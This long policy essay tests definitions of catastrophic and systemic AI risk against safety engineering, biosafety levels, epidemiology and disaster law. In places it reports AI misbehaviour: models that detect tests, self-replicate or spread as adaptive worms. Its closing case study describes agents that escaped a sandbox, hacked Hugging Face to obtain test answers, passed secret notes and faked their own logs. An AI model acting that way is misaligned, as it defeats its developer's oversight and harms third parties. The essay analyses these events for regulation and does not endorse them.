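Severity classes transfer well to AI, since people can judge how bad an outcome would be without knowing how a model works inside. But the scale needs more classes at the top. It puts a patient's death and a pandemic in the same highest class, which is reasonable for truck brakes but useless for a model that might help someone make a virus. A version for AI could add one class for more than 50 deaths and another for more than 10 million.

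The military standard also ranks remedies from best to worst: a design that removes the hazard, a design that reduces it, protective devices, warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. Under the standard, engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. For a general-purpose model, removing dangerous biology from the training data is near the top of the ranking, a filter on the answers is in the middle, and a usage policy that forbids weapons work is at the bottom.

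Someone with the right authority must formally accept any remaining risk. If that risk is Serious or High, a representative of the people exposed to it must also agree. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not provide for such a representative. It allows companies to use a risk matrix, with entries such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", but leaves each company to decide what "unlikely" and "high" mean.

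### The trouble with multiplying

Multiplying probability by severity can make very different risks look equal. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred deaths both give an expected toll of one death.

If these are yearly chances, the smaller disaster has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a century, and the larger one about 0.01 percent. Officials will probably be able to learn from the smaller disaster, but they will almost certainly never see the larger one, so they have no way to check its estimated probability. If its true chance is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the expected toll is ten deaths instead of one, and hardly anybody could tell those two probabilities apart.

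Both risks are catastrophic in the military matrix, so the likelier one gets the same rating or a worse one, and a risk of a million deaths can rank below a likelier risk of a hundred. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, instead wants companies to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. According to HSE, society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, adds that society considers some consequences unacceptable because they are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

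### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that "would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane", where "multiple" means two or more. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability per flight hour "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ or less. No single failure may cause it, however improbable that failure is.

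According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years logs 90 million hours. Over that time, a condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, so the manufacturer can expect never to see it. But all 100 conditions at the limit would together cause an average of nine accidents. Risks add up in the same way for an AI developer who sets separate limits for biology, cyberattack and loss of control, which is a good reason for the Code to require a judgement on the overall risk as well.

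AI has no obvious counterpart to the flight hour as a unit for measuring failure rates. If a developer used the single query and a model answered a billion queries a day, a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per query would mean one catastrophe a day on average.

The rule on single failures applies better to AI models. The FAA treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent, so a common-cause failure counts as a single failure. Under the same rule, the ten hospitals that share one model for drug orders could not count it as ten safeguards.

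The FAA also limits its use of numbers. It wants calculations to complement engineering judgement, and considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that something is extremely improbable. It does not think the probability of errors by crews or maintenance staff can feasibly be quantified at present. For some evacuation equipment, it stopped using probabilities because too many things can lead to an evacuation, and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. In this respect, a general-purpose model is more like an evacuation than an engine, because most of what can go wrong depends on what people do with it.

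### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer runs a model 3,000 times on dangerous requests and its safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1 percent.

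The tests therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. The rate may be zero, but if it were one in a thousand, a model that received 100,000 such requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. To show that the rate is probably below 10⁻⁹ per run, the developer would need about three billion runs without a failure.

Even the modest bound holds only if the test runs are independent and real use resembles the test. If the developer wrote 30 requests and ran each one 100 times, the runs are not independent, and the developer has learned a lot about those 30 requests but not much about any others. The comparison with machinery fails on the second condition.

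- **Use is open-ended.** An aircraft manufacturer knows roughly how high, how fast and in what weather an aircraft will fly. Nobody can list what millions of people will ask a model, or which tools they will connect to it.

- **Attackers adapt.** A storm does not look for the weakest rivet. An attacker whose request fails in English may try it in Welsh, or split it into ten innocent questions, and once one trick works, it may work nearly every time.

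- **Models change.** A developer may update the model every few weeks. The old tests are still evidence about the new version, but only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested, an ability that the Code lists among the possible sources of systemic risk. Unlike a turbine blade, such a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The Code calls for developers to provide evidence of "external validity", meaning that test results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test, and suggests documenting how the two settings differ. These measures are sensible, but they don't provide a number for correcting the 0.1 percent.

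Both engineering standards also leave out most deliberate harm. The Department of Defense defines mishaps as unintentional, and the FAA's definition of an external event "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". These methods were therefore not built for cases such as a person using a model to make a weapon, although weapons and cyberattacks are two of the risks that AI developers worry about most.

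### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires companies to reduce risks to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but not to zero. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the two and the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice.

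Suppose a precaution would prevent deaths and injuries worth £2 million. If it costs £3 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably still have to take it, because £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million. If it costs £200 million, the company could refuse. HSE has no formula for where "gross" begins, but the greater the risk, the further the cost must exceed the benefit before a company can refuse. HSE does not consider whether the particular company can afford the precaution. It also does not assume that a practice is good because the whole industry follows it, so a developer could not defend unmonitored tests by pointing out that its rivals don't monitor theirs either.

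The requirement to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) applies within limits. HSE's 2001 document divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and tolerable risks must still meet this requirement.

| Limit | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker: unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of anyone: broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1 million |
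| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more: intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 |

HSE describes these as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. The framework's principles have not changed and HSE still relies on them, though by June 2025 it was reviewing the ALARP guidelines for its inspectors.

The last row uses nearly the same casualty figure as California's definition of catastrophic risk, but adds a frequency. HSE based this criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It applies directly only to a major industrial site, so a government that wanted to use it for AI would first have to decide whether it applied to a model, a company or the whole industry. If it applied to each company, and 20 AI developers each ran an independent risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance of at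 least one such disaster would be about 1 in 250 a year.

The ALARP test itself is easier to apply to AI, because a developer can often see that a precaution is cheap and useful without knowing the exact failure rate. The test is also stricter than the Code in one respect. Under the Code, a company may proceed once it judges the risk acceptable, whereas the operator of a British factory with a tolerable risk must keep looking for reasonable ways to lower it.

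### Near misses, and two kinds of modelling

The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". An example would be the ventilator agent sending a fatal setting that a nurse cancels in time. HSE receives reports of near misses as well as deaths and injuries. The Code requires companies to consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss with their own model or a similar one can be a reason to reassess their whole safety framework. But the Code's reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents.

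Near-miss reporting suits AI because it doesn't require a failure rate or a disaster. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, since a company that doesn't monitor its models will have nothing to report, and when a model successfully deceives its developer, there is no near miss to count. The Code tries to make companies less afraid to report by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It would make sense to extend that assurance to near misses, because companies can usually keep them secret.

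The Code requires "risk modelling", a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a systemic risk might materialise. Many AI developers call this "threat modelling", but the Code avoids that name because it "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity", where analysts typically start from what they want to protect and who might attack it. The Code's own rules on theft describe a threat in this sense, in which about ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to €1 million trying to break in and steal a model's weights. Risk modelling covers this kind of attack and also the case of the ventilator agent, which a cybersecurity threat model would miss because there is no attacker.

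### Borrowed words

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI developers use the terms of safety engineering without the methods that gave those terms their meaning. They conflate safety, security and alignment with human values, and they test what a model can do without specifying where people will use it. Khlaaf proposes assessing a system within an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight.

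Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of AI in public institutions, objects to treating safety as a property of the model. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety emerges from how technology, people and organisations work together. With the same model, the ventilator agent may be safe on a ward with enough nurses and deadly on one with too few. Dobbe's *AI Safety Is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the international safety report.

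Developers' documents support much of this. OpenAI uses almost the same capability thresholds for harms that begin at just over 50 deaths and harms that begin in the thousands. A military engineer could not do that without formal approval, because the severity categories are fixed. Khlaaf's remedy is harder to apply to a chatbot open to everyone, because its domain is whatever users type, and a developer who narrows it gives up the generality that makes the product valuable. The remedy would work for a model that only vetted hospitals can use. The older standards also leave out deliberate attacks, so AI developers could not have adopted them unchanged.

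One reply to the critics is to supply the missing numbers. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that level to help set capability thresholds. For example, if a government tolerated a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance that a model would enable an attack killing 50 or more people, and 20 people a year attempted one, the model could add at most 1 in 100,000 to each person's chance of success.

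No experiment could confirm that directly, because by the calculation used for the 3,000 test runs, it would take about 300,000 volunteers, all of whom would have to fail. The number is still useful because it requires the developer to state how many attackers it expects and how much it relies on its safeguards, and outsiders can then dispute each figure. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company should release a model.

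### Safety cases

Another reply is the safety case, which can include numbers but doesn't depend on them. ASEMS's *Safety Case*, part of the British Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be convincing, understandable and sound, and must show that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the case brings together all of a project's safety information, and a shorter report summarises the arguments.

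A safety case for a new model might claim that novices cannot use it to make a pathogen. The developer could argue that the model lacks the knowledge, citing test results and trials with volunteers. If the model does have the knowledge, the developer must instead argue that filters block the dangerous answers, that monitoring catches people who get past the filters, and that the company can close their accounts before they learn enough. A reviewer can challenge any step. If monitoring takes a week to catch an attacker who can learn enough in a day, the argument fails even if the filters passed many tests.

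*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts safety arguments by their central claim. A developer may argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer make it once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

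OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These stages partly address Khlaaf's objection, because research, staff use and public release are different operating environments, and evidence that is sufficient for a few hundred employees may not be sufficient for a billion people. They do less to address the complaint that companies set their own standards, because OpenAI's requirement is its own policy, whereas HSE can reject a factory's safety case and stop the work.

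European law is closer to the British arrangement. The Code doesn't use the term "safety case", but a company that signs it must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting a model's systemic risks. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". For the pathogen case, these might include a published way to bypass the filters, or a new tool that lets the model order laboratory supplies.

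## Terms from public health and disaster management

AI developers and governments have borrowed the terms "safety levels", "contagion", "surveillance" and "emergency" from public health because its officials deal with whole populations and with dangers that spread. They have also borrowed terms from safety engineering, but safety engineers usually know what machine they are dealing with and where people will use it.

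### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Microbiology laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and each level adds precautions to those of the level below. The examples in the table come from the CDC, the US public-health agency. Most of the precautions come from *Biosafety Levels*, a guide by ASPR, the US health department's emergency-preparedness office.

| Level | Microbes | Example | Main precautions |
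|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | A harmless strain of *E. coli* | Standard practice and surfaces that are easy to clean |
| 2 | Moderate risk if inhaled, swallowed or touched | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Self-closing doors that lock, eyewash, equipment to decontaminate waste |
| 3 | Can spread through the air and kill | The tuberculosis bacterium | All experiments in safety cabinets or sealed enclosures, with air flowing into the laboratory and not out |
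| 4 | High risk of airborne infection, often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola and Marburg viruses | An isolated zone, with sealed cabinets or full-body suits that have their own air supply |

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published a Responsible Scaling Policy with AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on these four. A chess program would be at ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. ASL-3 was for models that had some ability to act autonomously or would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define its tests before training an ASL-3 model, and to pause if its models became too capable for its precautions.

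Each AI level had two sets of precautions, one for storing the model's weights and one for letting people use the model. Biosafety levels cover only something like the first, because laboratories don't give the public access to viruses such as Ebola. An AI developer has to keep the weights secure while millions of people use the model every day.

A laboratory also usually knows what a microbe does before it chooses a biosafety level. Doctors had seen patients with Ebola before anyone assigned the virus to level 4. A developer has to build a model first and then find out what it can do. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might gain a dangerous ability, such as a rocket boost. Anthropic therefore tested its models at intervals during training, and admitted that writing rules for systems nobody had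 built was like "building the airplane while flying it".

Anthropic (2026) found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and those results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. Where Anthropic was unsure, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it has used the ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025.

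Little remains of Anthropic's system of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2024 Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term for groups of safeguards. In 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was still listed as current on 2 December, uses the levels only to describe the safeguards on existing models. For future models, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, which is closer to a safety case than to a biosafety level.

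In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic used "catastrophic" for harms on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now uses the word for "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it is not adopting any statutory definition. A company can therefore have to report a "catastrophic risk" to California even when the potential harm is far smaller than what its own policy calls catastrophic.

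Biosafety specialists had already loosened their system of levels before Anthropic borrowed it. *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (Kojima, Bennett and colleagues, 2020), published by the World Health Organization (WHO), says earlier editions led to the "misconception" that a microbe's risk group directly determines the laboratory's level. The risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. WHO (2021) gives the example of COVID-19, where people can run a rapid test outside a laboratory but need much stricter controls to grow the virus. American laboratories still use the four levels, but the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is advisory and makes risk assessment its core principle.

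Likewise, a model available only to a vetted vaccine team poses a different risk from the same model open to everyone, or from a stolen copy with its filters removed. The levels worked reasonably well as a list of precautions that a company had to have ready, but badly as a way to sort models by danger, because nobody could say with confidence which level a model belonged in.

### Contagion and the reproduction number

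The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people one infected person infects. Its starting value, *R*₀, applies when everyone else is still susceptible. *The Failure of R0* explains that a disease can take hold in a population if its *R*₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

The same arithmetic works for a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Suppose each infected computer infects three others. One infection leads to 3, then 9, then 27, and the tenth round alone adds 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If owners have already repaired the flaw the worm exploits on 70 percent of computers, chosen at random, each infected machine infects an average of only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 others, and one infection leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in all, including the first. Repairing just over two-thirds of the computers is enough to make the outbreak die out, because at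 exactly two-thirds each infected machine infects an average of 3 × ⅓ = 1 other.

The computer worm Code Red reached hundreds of thousands of machines in less than a day, and another worm, Slammer, infected most of the machines vulnerable to it in about ten minutes, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). The paper also cites a result that the threshold for an infection to persist falls towards zero in networks where a few machines have a great many connections. Repairing machines at random may therefore not be enough in such networks.

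Researchers have begun to calculate *R* for AI agents that pass harmful instructions to one another. *AgentWorm* (2026) multiplies the number of agents that each infected agent contacts, five, by the share of attempts that succeed, 40 to 84 percent depending on the model, to get an *R*₀ between 2.0 and 4.2. The result depends heavily on the number of contacts. With two contacts and a 40 percent success rate, *R*₀ would be 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) stress in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that the *R*₀ of a disease also depends on behaviour and surroundings, so it is not a constant of the pathogen.

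The average also doesn't show how unevenly agents spread the infection. In the 12 simulated outbreaks that *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports, 53 percent of the 318 infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20 percent caused 69 percent of the transmissions. A company could prevent much of the spread by screening what the most widely read agents produce. *R* also fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, just as it does in an ordinary epidemic.

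AI may also make repairs less effective. An ordinary worm relies on particular flaws, so it stops spreading once owners repair them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine and let it spread on a test network. It runs openly available models on the computers it has taken over, so no AI company can cut off its access to them. Repairing one flaw on 70 percent of machines would have stopped the worm in the example above, but might hardly slow a worm that can look for another way in.

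#### Where the comparison misleads

Models mostly spread from a single source rather than from user to user, so the epidemiological term "common-source outbreak" describes their spread better than *R* does. An example of such an outbreak is a whole town falling ill after drinking from one contaminated well. If a million people download a model from one website, *R* is zero because none of them got it from another user. The term also fits the ten hospitals that share a model for drug orders. Keeping the hospitals apart would not help them, whereas it would help banks that pass losses to one another through loans.

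A model that copied itself without being told to would be more like a disease. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats this separately from worms that people release on purpose. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by 2025. Over two years, however, models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5 to 60 percent. The lack of attempts is reassuring about models' inclinations in those tests, but they might still be able to replicate if someone told them to.

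An *R* below 1 also does not guarantee safety against a deliberate attacker. If each machine infected by a worm infects an average of half a machine, one release causes an average of two infections, including the first. Unlike the source of a natural influenza outbreak, an attacker can release the worm a thousand times, infecting about 2,000 machines, and can aim each release at a power station or a hospital.

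The provider of a hosted model can repair it for every user within hours, which no vaccination campaign could match. But the repair does not reach copies that people have downloaded or stolen. The update channel is also a common source, meaning a single point from which one fault can reach many users, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed.

As Delamater and colleagues point out, *R*₀ does not measure severity. A single attack on a dam may flood a town even though its *R*₀ is zero, and a worm with an *R*₀ of 10 may only display a joke on each infected computer.

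### One in a million, a billion times

If a model seriously harms one user in a million each year, a service with a billion users will harm about 1,000 people a year. Each user's risk is tiny, since one in a million a year is the limit below which Britain's Health and Safety Executive calls a risk of death broadly acceptable. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1985 that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. If 10,000 especially vulnerable users each had a 1 percent chance of harm a year, they would account for about 100 cases, compared with 1,000 among the billion users.

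Definitions based on single incidents miss this harm. California's threshold of more than 50 victims applies to a single incident, but this case involves 1,000 incidents with one victim each. Under the European Code, a company must report each death, but only after it learns that its model was involved, and a family may never make the connection. The European definition of systemic risk covers this harm better in principle, because a risk can qualify through the model's reach.

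Testing before release would miss it too, because the developer would need about three million volunteers for a year to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case.

Regulators keep monitoring drugs for rare side effects after they go on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions, and analysts check whether there are more than expected. In 2021 the physician Peter Embi proposed "algorithmovigilance", a similar system for algorithms in health care. It would suit a hospital's diagnostic software better than a general-purpose chatbot, because a hospital has medical records and knows which patients the software assessed, whereas a chatbot's provider has the conversations but seldom learns what happened to the user afterwards.

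Even with good records, a rare harm can be hard to detect among cases that would have happened anyway. Suppose 100 people in a million suffer some mental-health crisis each year without AI, and a chatbot adds one more.

| Users monitored | Cases expected without AI | Extra cases | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10 | About 32 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 1,000 | About 316 |

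Random variation in the number of cases is roughly the square root of the expected number. Analysts in a country with 10 million users could not distinguish the ten extra cases from chance. Analysts who pooled the records of a billion users might, because the 1,000 extra cases would be about three times the usual variation. But they would need to know the background rate to well within 1 percent, and in practice nobody does. To estimate how many cases the chatbot caused, they would have to compare similar people who used it more and less, or look at what happened when the provider changed the model.

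Laboratory safety rules treat rare but very severe harms differently. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), which covers proposed rules for American research with biohazards, ties the duty to report to the biosafety level. At levels 3 and 4, an institution would have to report any incident, including a potential exposure that infects nobody. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer need not report the theft of a dangerous model's weights until somebody is hurt. A law that followed the laboratory rules would require developers to report any theft or escape of a highly capable model, as well as near misses.

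Governments could use both kinds of monitoring. Counting cases across a population suits harms that are individually small and frequent, such as dependence on a chatbot, but not an engineered pandemic, where it might already be too late by the time the first case is counted.

### Emergencies without a casualty figure

Disaster managers often define an emergency by whether people can cope with it, or by who has the authority to declare it. WHO's highest traditional alert, the public health emergency of international concern, depends mainly on procedure. The International Health Regulations define it as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. WHO's director-general decides whether an event qualifies, after consulting a committee of experts.

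The International Health Regulations set no number of deaths for declaring a public health emergency of international concern, so officials can act before anyone can count the victims. WHO declared one over polio in 2014, when the world had a few hundred cases a year, because the disease was crossing borders again and threatened to undo decades of work. Amendments that took effect in 2025 added a more serious category, the pandemic emergency, whose criteria include whether an outbreak exceeds, or is likely to exceed, what health systems can handle.

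A procedure of this kind for AI could have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone. It would need an institution that governments trusted and developers had to inform, and no international body meets both conditions. Developers also could not use it to work out what to test for before release, because nobody knows in advance what a committee will decide.

In 2017 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed a definition of global catastrophic biological risk that centres on capacity. It covers natural, accidental and deliberate events that could cause sudden, widespread disaster beyond the combined capacity of governments and private organisations to control. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so its deaths over a decade exceed the 10 million that Bostrom and Ćirković considered clearly enough for a global catastrophe. It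 does not fit the Johns Hopkins definition, however, because it is not sudden and health services know how to treat it.

#### Incident, hazard and disaster

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) proposes a set of terms made for AI. Experts and officials took more than 18 months to agree on them, according to *Name it to tame it*, the organisation's account of the work. The full definition of an *AI incident*, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces, covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system has directly or indirectly harmed people's health, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or damaged property, communities or the environment. Because the definition includes a series of events, the harm to the 1,000 scattered victims could count as one incident, which the Californian wording makes difficult.

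In the OECD's terminology, an *AI hazard* has not caused harm yet but plausibly could. The term covers events as well as sources of harm, so it includes what an engineer would call a near miss, such as the ventilator agent's cancelled setting. A *serious AI hazard* could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, according to the trade association techUK.

An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. If a fault in an AI model disables the drug-order system at ten hospitals, and hospitals in nearby towns take their patients, the failure may be only a serious incident. If the ten are the only hospitals on an island, the same fault, affecting the same number of patients, may be a disaster.

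This makes the definition awkward for a law about developers. A company can test whether its model gets doses wrong, but not whether an island has enough nurses. It could also fairly object if its duties became heavier because a government had cut health spending. The definition is more useful to the government, which can address a shortage of nurses.

On Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, a weakened society can collapse under a shock that it would once have absorbed. A fixed figure puts the shock in the same category whether it comes early or late, but a capacity test separates the two cases because it depends on whether people could cope.

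### The comparison with pandemics

Pandemics are also the best-known comparison for AI risk in general, because of the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published in May 2023. The statement places reducing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. It does not imply that AI would spread like a disease, or that measures against disease would work against AI.

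The two examples, pandemics and nuclear war, have little in common apart from their scale, which makes it fairly clear that the signatories did not mean to describe a mechanism. A pandemic can spread without anyone intending it, whereas a nuclear war starts when a few people decide to use weapons that governments have spent decades building.

Even the claim about priority is vague. "Alongside" could mean that AI deserves as much money and attention as pandemics, or only that it belongs on the same list. The sentence includes no probability of extinction. The listed risks also differ in severity, since COVID-19 killed millions without threatening extinction. A reader who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely could still sign because they believe even a small chance of it deserves serious effort. Another could sign because they think it likely within ten years. These two signatories would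 disagree about almost any law that imposed a burden.

This vagueness probably helped the public statement collect signatures, which is a legitimate aim, but it also means that officials can't derive a policy from the statement. Vaccines and hospital beds would help with an AI-assisted pathogen, but neither they nor a treaty that limits warheads would help with a model that evades its developer's control.

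Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19. An attack with a weapon developed this way would be an AI catastrophe and, if the weapon were contagious, would also cause a pandemic. A forecaster who added separate estimates of the two risks would count that pandemic twice.

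## Seven cases put through the definitions

Lawyers who agree on the facts of an AI disaster can still disagree about whether it was systemic or catastrophic. The table applies five sets of definitions to one real event and six invented ones. For each invented event, it shows whether a developer that foresaw the event would have to count it as a risk under each set. For the real event, it shows whether the event qualifies as it happened. "Arguable" means a competent lawyer could defend either answer.

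In the invented cases, each model is on sale in Europe, is among the most advanced of its time and exceeds the compute thresholds. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would lower California's compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, the same as Europe's. The AB 1 column assumes that the bill lowers the casualty figure to one death or serious injury and adds recursive self-improvement, but keeps SB 53's $1 billion damage figure, its single-incident requirement and its list of causes.

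| Case | EU systemic risk | SB 53 catastrophic risk | AB 1 version | Financial systemic risk | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Arguable | No | No, but reportable | No | Malfunction |
| Expert help with a pathogen that kills 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Malicious use |
| 400 thefts by unsupervised agents, $3 billion in total | Probably yes | Arguable | Arguable | No | Malicious use or malfunction |
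| Faulty update halts care in hundreds of hospitals | Arguable | No | No | No | Malfunction |
| Chatbot contributes to 1,000 separate deaths | Arguable | No | Arguable, probably no | No | Malfunction or systemic |
| Institutions hand over decisions for good | Arguable | No | No, except perhaps in AI research | No | Systemic |
| AI trading wipes out $1 trillion in share value | Arguable | No | No | Arguable | No clear place |

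### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. Agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that apparently nobody had told them to. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other secret notes, and that 700 joined the attack.

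The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026). Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. The political consequences were larger. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*, 2026). OpenAI asked the state to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

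The known harm in this case is too small to meet SB 53's definition. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, so two of the three listed causes were present. But the known damage is far below $1 billion, and there are no reports of deaths or injuries, so the case would not meet even a threshold of one victim.

Whether OpenAI had to report the incident is a harder question. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require kinds of harm that did not occur here. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the break-in had to meet all three of its conditions.

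This condition requires the agents to have used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had just used every available means to solve the task. According to Mission Local, METR's later investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the condition much easier to meet.

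The deception must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking on a set task, not deception or an attack on another company. Their reading fits the words better, since "this behavior" refers back to the deception. OpenAI could answer that any hacking test invites a model to get round defences, and that deception is part of hacking.

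Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. A break-in that cost little and injured nobody falls far short of 50 victims. But two of the causes the law lists occurred together, in a system that its developer believed it had contained. The statute does not specify a baseline for the increase. If the models could do this all along, the incident revealed a risk without increasing it, but if the baseline is what OpenAI believed the day before, the increase was large.

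This is why Bauer-Kahan's office calls it "unclear" whether the attack met the threshold for reporting. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to capture every hack that involves an AI company. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

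The state might still have received some information through another requirement in SB 53. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries would contain little if the developer had done little assessment.

AB 1 would make incidents like this one reportable within 24 hours. Newsweek reports that it would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training or use. The shorter deadline might have helped less than it seems if, like SB 53's, it ran from the developer's discovery of the incident. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests. But OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, so the two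 sides could have argued for months about when the 24 hours began.

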